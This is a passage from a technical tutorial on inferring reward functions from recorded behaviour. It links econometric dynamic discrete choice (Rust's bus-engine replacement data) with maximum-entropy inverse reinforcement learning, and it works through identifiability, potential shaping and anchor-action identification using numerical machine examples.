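# Learning reward functions from trajectories by empirical risk minimisation under the Bellman equation

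## What is observed, what is estimated, and what is the Bellman equation?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent is rewarded for from records of what it did, such as a physician's choices of treatment or a driver's choices of route. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Econometricians study the inverse problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. They follow people who choose repeatedly among a few options, with each choice affecting what happens later, and try to recover the preferences behind the choices.

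*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026; first circulated in 2025) fits the reward by minimising an average loss over the records, much as one fits a regression. The loss has two parts, both of which rest on a model of the agent. One measures how badly the fitted choices match the recorded ones. The other measures how far the fitted values are from satisfying the Bellman equation, a consistency condition that ties the value of acting now to the value of the situation that follows.

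### A manager and his buses

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the Madison (Wisconsin) Metropolitan Bus Company. Every month, for every bus, he could keep the engine and do routine maintenance, or replace it with a new or rebuilt one. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used Zurcher's records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985 to try to infer the costs that would make his decisions optimal.

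The records consist of monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. They reduce to one row per bus and month: the mileage on the engine, whether Zurcher kept or replaced it, and the mileage a month later. No row contains a reward. Rust knew that a replacement cost about $8,000 for the buses he concentrated on. He had no figures for maintenance and operating costs and no log of breakdowns, and Zurcher's own sense of how much goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down was unrecorded. So Rust combined all of these into a single function of mileage and estimated that function.

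In the general problem too, the data are N rows (s, a, s') taken from trajectories, which are records of the states visited, the actions taken and the states that followed.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bus case | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | state | miles on the engine | yes |
| a | action, from a finite set | keep or replace | yes |
| s' | next state | miles one month later | yes |
| P | transition probabilities: the chance of each s' after action a in state s | how far a bus runs in a month; replacement restarts the count at zero | only through the sampled s' |
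| π | policy: the probability of each action in each state | the chance of replacement at a given mileage | only through the sampled a |
| r | reward function: the immediate payoff of a in s | minus the month's running costs, and minus the price of the engine if Zurcher replaces it | no |
| β | discount factor: the weight, below 1, on payoffs one step later | how much next month's costs count today | no; analysts usually assume a value |
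| Q | value of taking a in s now and behaving optimally afterwards | minus the long-run cost of keeping, or of replacing | no |
| V | value of being in s, before choosing | minus the long-run cost of owning a bus at that mileage | no |

Kang and colleagues aim to estimate the reward function r with the smallest possible squared error, averaged over the states and actions that the agent visits. (The data contain no observations from states it never reaches.) This error cannot be minimised directly because r is not in the data. Instead, r has to be inferred from behaviour, which requires a model of how rewards produce behaviour.

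### The soft Bellman equation

An agent that maximises discounted reward almost always has one best action in each state. In Rust's simplest version of the bus model, this means the agent replaces an engine once its mileage reaches a fixed threshold. But Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000. A model with a fixed threshold gives such a record probability zero, so the model needs some randomness.

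Machine-learning researchers usually get it by giving the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent then picks its policy to maximise

E[ Σₜ βᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

The weight on entropy is 1 here and below. If the weight is different, dividing the reward and all the values by it gives an equivalent problem with weight 1. Setting the weight to 1 fixes the scale of r, so that raising the Q of one action by 1 multiplies its odds against any other action by e, about 2.7.

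Write V(s) for the most the agent can expect from state s onwards, entropy included. Then by definition

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[ V(s') | s, a ].

From next month on, the agent faces the same problem again, only starting from s'. So all that remains to settle in state s is one probability distribution over actions:

V(s) = max over π of { Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H(π(·|s)) }.

This is a small calculus problem. With a multiplier η for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, the first-order condition for each action is Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0. Hence log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) minus something that does not depend on the action, and normalising gives the softmax policy

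π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b).

It follows that Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is the same number for every action, namely the log of the sum in the denominator. The quantity inside the maximum is the average of exactly these differences, so

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a),

and putting this into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[ log Σ_b exp Q(s',b) | s, a ].

"Soft" refers to the log-sum, a smooth approximation to the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. The log-sum is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions.

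Suppose that at some mileage Q is −10 for keeping the engine and −11 for replacing it. The softmax gives replacement a probability of 1/(1+e), or 0.27. The average Q under that policy is −10.27 and the entropy is 0.58. Their sum is −9.69, the same value the log-sum formula gives.

For a given r, P and β, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof. If two candidate Q-functions differ by at most Δ anywhere, their log-sums do too. The right-hand side of the equation multiplies the log-sums by β, so evaluating it once for each candidate gives new Q-functions that differ by at most βΔ. Repeating this update therefore brings every starting guess to the same Q, though slowly if β is close to 1.

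Rewards determine Q, and Q determines the policy. Inferring rewards from behaviour means reversing these two steps, and recovering Q from behaviour is the harder one. Given Q and the transition probabilities, we can compute the reward directly as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[ V(s') | s, a ].

### Taste shocks in place of entropy

Rust instead attributed the randomness to things Zurcher knew about each bus that the odometer does not show. He objected to the common fix of computing an optimal rule and then adding an error term, because the agent then optimises in the theory but makes mistakes in the statistical model. He put the unobserved considerations inside the decision problem, so the payoff of action a becomes r(s,a) + ε(a). The agent sees the shock ε(a) before choosing, but the analyst never sees it. The agent deterministically takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), and its choices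 look random to the analyst because the shocks are hidden.

Let the shocks be independent across actions and months, with a Gumbel distribution (also called type 1 extreme value) centred to have mean zero:

Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x + γ))), with γ ≈ 0.577.

The probability that every Q(s,a) + ε(a) lies below x is the product of the separate probabilities. In that product the exponents add up, and the result is

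exp(−exp(−(x + γ − log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)))).

This is the same Gumbel distribution shifted by the log-sum. The expected value of the best option is therefore log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), which is the V of the entropy model. By a standard integral, the probability that action a is the best option is the softmax. Since V and the policy are the same in both models, the equation for Q is also the same. If the shocks have a nonzero mean, every Q shifts by the same constant and the policy does not change.

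The two models agree because the bonus for unpredictability in one equals the average shock of the chosen action in the other, where the shocks represent what Zurcher saw and Rust did not. The agent chooses an action it rarely takes only when that action's shock is unusually large. The expected shock of an action, given that the agent chose it, is −log π(a|s), which in the example above is 1.31 for replacing and 0.31 for keeping. Averaged over the agent's choices, this is 0.58, which is the entropy.

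Kang's theorem is that the two models generate the same distribution of trajectories when given the same r and β, so no number of (s, a, s') rows can distinguish them. Choosing between them is therefore a matter of interpretation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, favour the shocks because they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own decision rule. But to use shocks, Rust had to assume that they influence later shocks and later mileage only through the recorded state and the action taken, which he himself called a strong assumption. A hidden fault that stays with one bus for years would violate it.

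Kang and colleagues describe the equivalence as a folk theorem and credit its first observation to Ermon and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences*. They credit the additive form of the shocks to Rust's work, including his 1994 survey of the econometric model. Ermon and colleagues made the slightly different claim that discrete choice models *generalize* maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. That seems more careful, since an econometrician can use other shocks, such as normal ones, for which the log-sum formula no longer holds. The equivalence also depends on the kind of entropy. Rawat and Rust point out that the original maximum-entropy model of 2008 used the entropy of whole trajectories, including randomness in the transitions, and so tended to produce risk-seeking behaviour when transitions are random. The 2010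 version, which counts only the randomness of the policy, matches dynamic discrete choice.

### Empirical risk

Fitting a function to the rows requires a loss, a number for each row that is large when the fit is bad. The empirical risk is the average loss over the N rows, and the expected risk is the average loss over the distribution that produced them. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the smallest empirical risk from some class, such as neural networks of a given size, in the hope that the two risks are close when there is enough data.

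The plainest case is the negative log-likelihood. Take a candidate Q, compute its softmax policy π_Q, and charge each row −log π_Q(a|s). Because log π_Q(a|s) is Q(s,a) minus the log-sum, the empirical risk is

(1/N) Σᵢ [ log Σ_b exp Q(sᵢ,b) − Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) ].

With the earlier numbers, the loss is 0.31 for a month in which Zurcher kept the engine and 1.31 for a month in which he replaced it. Suppose he replaces with probability p in this state and the candidate gives probability q. The expected loss is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q), and setting its derivative to zero gives q = p. Minimising the expected risk therefore returns the agent's true policy in every state it visits. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and when it is used alone, without a reward function, it is called behavioural cloning.

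This loss does not use the next state s', which is one of the three entries in each row. Adding the same number to the Q values of keeping and replacing in any state changes neither the policy nor the loss. Behaviour therefore determines the differences between Q values in each state but not their level. This is why many rewards fit the same trajectories, and why the loss needs a second term based on the Bellman equation.

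### Why the reward and not only the policy

The policy is enough to predict what Zurcher will do next month under unchanged conditions. Kang and colleagues state that imitation is the strictly easier problem and that behavioural cloning is the better tool for it.

The reward is needed to predict behaviour when conditions change. If the price of a bus engine doubles, a policy fitted to the old records still gives the old replacement rates. With an estimate of r, one can subtract the price increase from the payoff of replacing an engine and solve the soft Bellman equation again to get a new policy. Rust used his model in a similar way to derive a demand curve for replacement engines. Ermon and colleagues studied how herders in Ethiopia move, with the aim of simulating what they would do if resources, access rules or the climate changed.

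Rawat and Rust give a case where the policy alone, without the reward, would have been nearly useless. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show how people respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used this estimated reward to predict the effects of other taxes. Their model predicts that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

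If only the reward changes, Kang and colleagues note, an analyst can attach the new reward to the logged rows and run an off-the-shelf algorithm for learning from fixed data, without estimating P. If the transitions change (for example, engines wear differently or roads close), the analyst has to model the new P. In both cases the prediction is only as good as the estimated reward, which can be wrong even if it reproduces past behaviour perfectly.

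### From two literatures to one loss

The idea of inferring an objective from optimal behaviour is older than either literature. Rawat and Rust trace a control-theory branch to Kalman in 1964. Rust described his task in a footnote to the bus paper as the "inverse" of the usual one in operations research, which is to derive the best replacement rule from the costs. Stuart Russell posed the question for machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell proposed a first set of algorithms in 2000. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward for training artificial agents.

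They chose a reward under which the expert outperforms every alternative policy by a margin. This standard is hard to apply because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. Ziebart and colleagues replaced it with the maximum-entropy principle, which selects, among the policies that match the expert's average behaviour on chosen features, the one that is otherwise as random as possible. The solution is the softmax policy, so machine learning researchers had arrived at equations that Rust published in 1987.

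Econometricians wanted the exact reward, for counterfactuals, and got it by solving the Bellman equation, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many states. Machine-learning researchers mostly wanted agents that behave well, and their methods scaled much further. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips. The 2025 formulation of Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain is meant to recover the exact reward at large scale. It keeps the negative log-likelihood, adds an average squared violation of the Bellman equation, and minimises the sum by gradient steps on the rows (s, a, s'), with no separate estimate of P.

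## Why do many reward functions fit the same trajectories?

Even if an analyst had unlimited trajectories and so knew the policy π and the transition probabilities P exactly, many reward functions would still fit. The range of reward functions that fit depends on how the agent chooses its actions, and it is widest when the agent never chooses at random.

### Agents that always take a best action

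Without the entropy bonus and the taste shocks, the agent always takes an action with the highest Q. If r is zero everywhere, every policy collects a total of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one in the records. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and the zero reward is always among them. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by a margin.

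Many rewards still fit after the zero reward is ruled out. One gives 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention rewards of this kind in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Under such a reward, a physician gives certain treatments because she likes giving those treatments. Multiplying any reward that fits by a positive number also produces another that fits.

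A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called the potential, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[ Φ(s') | s, a ].

In effect, each state now comes with a bonus Φ(s), and the action that leads to a state pays for its bonus one step early, at the discounted price. Along a trajectory the bonuses and the charges cancel, except for the bonus in the first state, which no action paid for:

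Σₜ βᵗ [ Φ(sₜ) − β Φ(sₜ₊₁) ] = Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose s₀, so every policy gains the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for use in training, where a programmer can add a potential to reward progress towards a distant goal without changing which behaviour is optimal. The theorem also means that someone trying to infer the reward cannot use optimal behaviour alone to distinguish the original reward from the altered one.

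Shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. In one particular environment other changes preserve them too, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. For rewards of the form r(s,a), their condition is that r̃ has the same optimal actions as r exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

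r̃(s,a) + β E[ Ψ(s') | s, a ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for the rest. Here Ψ is the value function under r̃. So one can pick the value of every state at will, and then set the reward of each inferior action anywhere below the level that would make it a tie. The records show that an action is worse, but they contain nothing about how much worse.

### Every reward that fits a softmax policy

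An agent that follows the soft Bellman equation sometimes takes inferior actions, and how often it takes them shows how inferior they are, which removes much of the ambiguity about the reward. Under the zero reward, all of its Q-values are equal and it takes every action equally often, so the zero reward fits only the uniform policy. Doubling the reward also changes the policy, unless the policy was already uniform.

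Shaping survives, because it adds the same Φ(s₀) to every policy's total and leaves the entropy alone. Cao and colleagues show that nothing else does. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any bounded function v of the state. Then the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β E[ v(s') | s, a ]

makes π the agent's optimal policy and v its value function, and no other reward does both.

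To prove it, try Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the probabilities in a state sum to one, the log-sum of this Q is

log Σₐ π(a|s) exp v(s) = v(s).

The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is therefore r(s,a) + β E[v(s') | s,a]. Substituting the formula for r cancels the two expectations and leaves log π(a|s) + v(s), which is Q. This Q therefore solves the equation. The equation has only one bounded solution, so this is the agent's Q, and its softmax is π.

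Conversely, suppose some reward r leads the agent to π, and let V be the corresponding value function. The softmax formula gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s') | s,a]. Solving for r gives the formula above with v = V, so that formula covers every reward that fits.

Cao and colleagues prove the first half differently, by applying Jensen's inequality at the states where the agent's value function is furthest above and furthest below v. The uniqueness argument is shorter, and it also works for a continuous state such as mileage if log π is bounded.

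If two rewards fit the same policy, with value functions v₁ and v₂, subtracting one formula from the other leaves

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − β E[ Φ(s') | s, a ], with Φ = v₁ − v₂.

Two rewards thus produce the same policy exactly when one is a shaped version of the other. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, almost two decades before the entropy-regularised version. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) reached it through work on training agents, in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the freely chosen potential in the 1999 shaping result and the freely chosen value function in Cao and colleagues' result describe the same freedom in choosing a reward.

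Counting equations and unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent equations in each state, because its probabilities sum to one. These n(k − 1) equations leave n unknowns, which are the values v(s), one for each state. More rows would improve the estimates of π and P but would not remove these unknowns, because the theorem already takes both as exact. One of the n unknowns is fairly harmless, since adding c to v in every state only adds (1 − β)c to every reward. The others can change what one would infer about the agent from the reward.

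### A machine with two states

In a simple example, a machine is either good or worn, and each month its owner keeps it or replaces it. If the owner keeps a good machine, it is equally likely to be good or worn next month. If the owner keeps a worn machine, it stays worn. A replacement is always good. The discount factor is 0.9. The owner keeps a good machine 80% of the time and a worn one 40% of the time.

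Here are the rewards for two choices of v, written as (value of good, value of worn):

| State | Action | Next state | Probability of the action | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | good or worn, ½ each | 0.8 | −0.22 | 3.03 |
| good | replace | good | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| worn | keep | worn | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.42 |
| worn | replace | good | 0.6 | −0.51 | −4.51 |

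With v = (0, 0), the rewards are the logs of the probabilities. With v = (10, 5), the reward for keeping a good machine is log 0.8 + 10 − 0.9 × 7.5 = 3.03, where 7.5 is the average of 10 and 5. The reward for replacing a worn machine is log 0.6 + 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.51.

Both columns produce exactly the same behaviour, but with different rewards for the owner of a worn machine. In the first column, the immediate reward for replacing the machine is 0.41 higher than for keeping it, and the future doesn't affect the choice because both states are worth the same. In the second column, the immediate reward for replacing it is 4.09 lower. The owner still replaces it because a good machine is worth 5 more than a worn one, or 4.5 after discounting, which makes the net advantage of replacing 0.41 again.

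That 0.41 is log(0.6/0.4), and it is all that the records determine about this choice. For a general v, the immediate advantage of replacing a worn machine is

0.41 − 0.9 [ v(good) − v(worn) ],

so any gap in value above about 0.45 reverses the ranking. Anyone who knows what machines cost will find the second column more believable, but that knowledge comes from outside the records.

Existing methods can produce the result in the first column. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming a constant value function, which means that the agent ignores the future. Such methods will fit the owner's behaviour perfectly and infer that the owner enjoys replacing worn machines.

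### Why the likelihood cannot choose between them

The negative log-likelihood stays the same when all the Q-values in a state rise by the same amount. Changing v for the machine has this effect, because Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). With v = (0, 0), the Q-values of keeping and replacing are −0.22 and −1.61 in the good state and −0.92 and −0.51 in the worn state. With v = (10, 5), they are 9.78 and 8.39 in the good state and 4.08 and 4.49 in the worn state. For both sets, the loss is 0.22 for a month in which the owner keeps a good machine and 0.51 for one in which the owner replaces a worn machine. In the long run the machine is good 60% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.57 for both sets, and no other Q has a lower expected loss.

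The gradient also gives no information about the average Q in a state. The derivative of a row's loss with respect to Q(s,b) is π_Q(b|s), minus 1 if b is the recorded action, and these derivatives sum to zero over the actions. If Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, gradient descent therefore leaves the average Q in each state at its starting value. In a neural network the states share parameters, so the averages do change during training, but the loss doesn't push them towards their true values. The averages, and any reward computed from them, then depend on the initialisation and the architecture.

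Adding the next states to the likelihood does not help identify r. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of policy probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities do not depend on r. Writing the likelihood in terms of r and solving for Q each time, as Rust did, does not help either unless one also restricts the form of r, because a reward and all its shaped versions give the same policy and hence the same likelihood.

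### Is imitation the easier problem?

Kang and colleagues compare the solutions of the two problems to argue that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the reward. Any Q whose softmax is the agent's policy solves behavioural cloning. A solution to the reward problem must also satisfy the Bellman equation at an action whose reward is known (an anchor action), so it always solves behavioural cloning as well. But a solution to cloning may not solve the reward problem. Both sets of Q-values for the machine are perfect solutions for cloning, and at most one of them yields the true reward.

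This is sound as a claim about information. Cloning needs no next states, discount factor or known rewards, and anyone who has solved the reward problem also has the policy. The theorem of Cao and colleagues strengthens the claim by showing that a compatible reward exists for every policy that gives all actions positive probability. So if the reward can be any function, requiring the Bellman equation to hold rules out none of these policies and cannot improve the estimate of the policy.

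But Kang and colleagues also conclude that imitation is computationally and statistically more tractable, which does not follow from comparing the solutions alone. A loss with many minimisers is not necessarily faster to minimise, and an extra requirement can reduce the amount of data needed if it is both true and restrictive. Suppose the running cost of a bus rises linearly with mileage, so that the reward has only a slope and a replacement cost to estimate. The Bellman equation then links the replacement rate at each mileage to the rates at all the others. Records at common mileages therefore help to estimate replacement rates at rare ones, where a flexible cloned policy has little data to learn from.

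The claim also covers only the prediction of actions in states that the agent visits. When a cloned policy runs on its own, its small mistakes can lead it to states that are rare in the records. Measuring how much this matters requires experiments.

### What other kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues place the result in a wider framework. They treat each source of data as a function from rewards to data, and work out which rewards it maps to the same data. They also let the reward depend on the next state, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose keeping a good machine gives a reward of 2 if it stays good and 0 if it wears out, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected reward is the same as if the reward were 1 either way, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically. They call such a change redistribution. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends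 only on s and a.

| What the analyst knows exactly | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Q-function, soft or ordinary | redistribution over next states |
| softmax policy | redistribution and potential shaping |
| trajectories from a softmax policy | the same, plus the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach |
| all the optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps those actions optimal |
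| noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | shaping with the same potential in every starting state, plus the rewards of unreachable transitions |

Adamczyk and colleagues, whose rewards also depend on the next state, write that any change which leaves the optimal policy intact must be potential shaping. Because of redistribution, this is true only after averaging over the next state.

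In the table's comparisons, a person sees two fragments of behaviour and says which is better. In the noisy version, the odds of preferring one fragment are e raised to the power of its total reward minus the other's. An analyst who can ask about fragments of any length can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose total is zero, and the log-odds are then the reward of that transition. Error-free answers would be less informative, because they reveal only the order of the totals and not their scale. Similarly, an agent that sometimes takes inferior actions reveals more about its reward function than one that always acts optimally. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

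An analyst who wants a good policy for the same environment can pick any reward in the shaping family, but in a new environment the choice can matter a great deal. For example, if kept machines stopped wearing out, the predicted keeping rates would still be 80% for good machines and 40% for worn ones under the first column of machine rewards, but 97% and 7% under the second.

So far the agent has had no last period. Cao and colleagues generalise a result of Kim and colleagues (2021) about agents who face a known last period and have the same reward function in every period. With one decision left and no resale value, there are no later rewards to consider, so the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their immediate rewards. The owner of a worn machine would then keep it 40% of the time under the first column and 98% of the time under the second, so data on last decisions would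 distinguish the two columns. Decisions in earlier periods show how the states compare with each other. The last and earlier decisions together determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that the actions move the agent among the states in sufficiently varied ways. This condition fails if, for example, the states always alternate between two groups, because adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/β from every reward in the other then changes no decision. The result does not apply to Zurcher's records, which contain no month that he treated as his last.

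Records of many agents that share one reward function but act in different environments are often enough to resolve the ambiguity. However, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of such agents can fully resolve it if the state includes a variable that evolves entirely on its own, such as the weather. An agent that received a bonus on rainy days would act exactly as before, since none of its actions can bring rain.

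## What extra information makes the reward unique?

The policy and the transition probabilities leave one number undetermined for each state, the value v(s). Making the reward unique requires information that determines all of these numbers. According to *Identification and Anchors*, part of the documentation for the EconIRL software library, the econometric approach is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. Other approaches compare several agents or restrict the form of the reward function.

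### One known reward in every state

The action with the known reward is called the anchor action, written a_s because it may differ between states. If the agent follows the soft Bellman equation and the analyst knows β, P, π and the reward r(s,a_s) for every state the agent visits, then exactly one Q-function and one reward function fit. Kang and colleagues attribute this theorem to Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). They trace its first step to Hotz and Miller's *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993), which showed that choice probabilities correspond one to one to differences between Q-values.

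That step follows from the softmax formula, which gives log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) for any two actions. Write f(s) for Q(s,a_s), the Q-value of the anchor. Every other Q-value in the state is then

Q(s,a) = f(s) + log π(a|s) − log π(a_s|s),

so only f remains to be found. Since Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action, V(s) is f(s) − log π(a_s|s). Putting this into the Bellman equation at the anchor action gives

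f(s) = r(s,a_s) + β E[ f(s') − log π(a_s'|s') | s, a_s ].

The analyst knows everything in this equation except f, and the equation is linear in f. The log-sum has dropped out because the policy already supplies what it would have contributed.

The true Q-function satisfies this equation, so a solution exists. It is the only bounded solution, by the same argument used for the soft Bellman equation. If two candidates for f differ by at most Δ, their right-hand sides differ by at most βΔ, because the known terms cancel. Since β < 1, any two bounded solutions must be equal. The policy and f then determine the other Q-values, and every reward follows from r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V(s') | s,a].

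The argument also involves only states that the data cover, because a softmax agent sometimes takes the anchor action, so any state that can follow it also appears in sufficiently long records. If there are finitely many states and the analyst knows the anchor's reward in only some of them, one free number remains for each of the other states.

The equation has a simple interpretation if we write it in terms of V:

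V(s) = r(s,a_s) − log π(a_s|s) + β E[ V(s') | s, a_s ].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the policy of always taking the anchor action, with −log π(a_s|s) added to the reward each time. Its solution is nevertheless the value of the policy the agent actually follows, and taste shocks explain why. An owner who must commit to replacement before seeing this month's shocks can expect Q(s,a_s), while one who is free to choose after seeing them can expect V(s). The difference is −log π(a_s|s), so a payment of this size would compensate the owner for losing the choice. An owner who always replaces and always receives the payment is therefore exactly as well off as one who chooses freely. The payment is large in states where the agent rarely chooses the anchor action.

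V therefore depends only on the anchor action's rewards, its choice probabilities and the transitions that follow it. A rarely chosen action makes a poor anchor because its log-probability is hard to estimate.

### The machine with a known replacement cost

Take the machine from the previous section, and suppose that replacing it costs 5 in both states. The owner replaces a good machine 20% of the time and a worn one 60% of the time. Since a replacement is always good, the equation for the good state is

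f(good) = −5 + 0.9 [ f(good) − log 0.2 ] = −5 + 0.9 [ f(good) + 1.609 ].

Collecting terms gives 0.1 f(good) = −3.552, so f(good) = −35.515. The equation for the worn state has the same right-hand side, because replacement costs the same there and leads to the same next state, so f(worn) = −35.515 too.

Subtracting the log-probability of replacing gives the values:

V(good) = −35.515 + 1.609 = −33.906
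V(worn) = −35.515 + 0.511 = −35.004

The calculation for an owner who always replaces gives the same answer for the good state. Each month contributes −5 + 1.609 = −3.391, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 gives −33.91.

Adding the log-probability of keeping to each value gives the Q-values for keeping, −33.906 − 0.223 = −34.129 and −35.004 − 0.916 = −35.920. The last step subtracts the discounted value of the next state. A good machine that is kept has an average next value of −34.455, and a worn one stays worn:

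r(good, keep) = −34.129 + 0.9 × 34.455 = −3.12
r(worn, keep) = −35.920 + 0.9 × 35.004 = −4.42

So a good machine costs 3.12 a month to run and a worn one 4.42. In the current month, replacing a worn machine is 0.58 worse than keeping it, but the owner usually replaces it anyway because a good machine is worth 1.10 more, or 0.99 after discounting.

The claim that the cost is the same in both states matters more here than the figure of 5. If the cost were 6 in both, every value would fall by 10 and every reward by 1, but worn machines would still cost 1.30 more to run than good ones. The gap in value between the two states is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 whatever the common cost is.

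Errors in the policy affect the values more than the rewards. If the analyst estimated the replacement rate for good machines at 22% instead of 20%, V(good) would be off by 0.95 and V(worn) by 0.86. The running costs would be off by only 0.16 for good machines and 0.09 for worn ones, because most of the error in the values is a shift common to both states, and a common shift of c changes the rewards by only 0.1c.

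### Two agents with the same reward

An analyst who knows none of the rewards can still make progress by comparing agents that share a reward function but face different circumstances. Let p be the probability that a good machine wears out during a month in which its owner keeps it. The log-odds of keeping it are

r(good, keep) − r(good, replace) − 0.9 p [ V(good) − V(worn) ].

An owner with a higher p has more to lose by keeping the machine. The first two terms are the same for both owners, so the difference between their log-odds depends only on how much more each owner values a good machine than a worn one. The owners' replacement rates give the difference between these two gaps in value. Together, the two differences determine both gaps.

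Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Let one agent have discount factor β and transition probabilities P, and the other β̃ and P̃. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − β E_P[ w(s') | s, a ] = w̃(s) − β̃ E_P̃[ w̃(s') | s, a ] for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Each side is a shaping term, so the condition means that adding a constant is the only change of reward that counts as potential shaping for both agents. Under this condition, the two policies determine the reward function up to a constant, if the agents have one in common at all.

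This definition is awkward to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues turn it into a calculation. For each action a, they place the matrices I − βP_a and I − β̃P̃_a side by side, where P_a contains the transition probabilities after a. They then stack these blocks for all the actions. With n states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. For three experts the required rank is 3n − 1, and the pattern continues for more experts.

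If the two agents differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simpler. The matrix formed by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must have rank n − 1. For the machine, keeping minus replacing gives the rows (−½, ½) and (−1, 1), which have the required rank of 1. If the true rewards are the anchored ones and a second owner has a discount factor of 0.5, that owner keeps good machines 83% of the time and worn ones 51% of the time. The reward with v = (0, 0) in the previous section predicts 80% and 40% for every discount factor, because under it the future never matters. The reward with v = (10, 5) predicts 92% and 86% for this owner. The second owner's records would therefore rule out both rewards.

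An advantage of comparing agents over using an anchor is that the data can contradict the assumption that the agents share a reward. The machine example gives four equations of rank three, which usually have no solution if the two owners have different rewards. With an anchor, the linear equation has a solution for any policy that gives every action positive probability, so records from one agent can never show that the assumed reward was wrong.

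The method fails when the state includes something that evolves on its own, like the weather, as the previous section explained. It can also fail in practice when the rank condition holds but the two environments are nearly alike. If good machines wear out with probability 0.50 for one owner and 0.49 for the other, the last step in calculating the gap in value is to divide by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which magnifies errors in the log-odds about 110 times. With wear probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the magnification is less than 3.

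A tiny error in estimating a transition matrix can change its rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a margin for error. If every estimated matrix is within ε of the true one, the true environments satisfy the condition as long as the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions.

Their experiments agree with the theory. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, which is 2 × 18 − 1. In a grid of 100 cells, where an agent's moves sometimes went astray, they recovered the reward up to a constant, both from two experts with different amounts of noise and from two with different discount factors. The experiments used the experts' exact policies, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how many trajectories an analyst would need.

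### Rewards that do not depend on the action

A single agent can be enough if its reward depends only on the state. In that case the immediate rewards cancel when we compare two actions:

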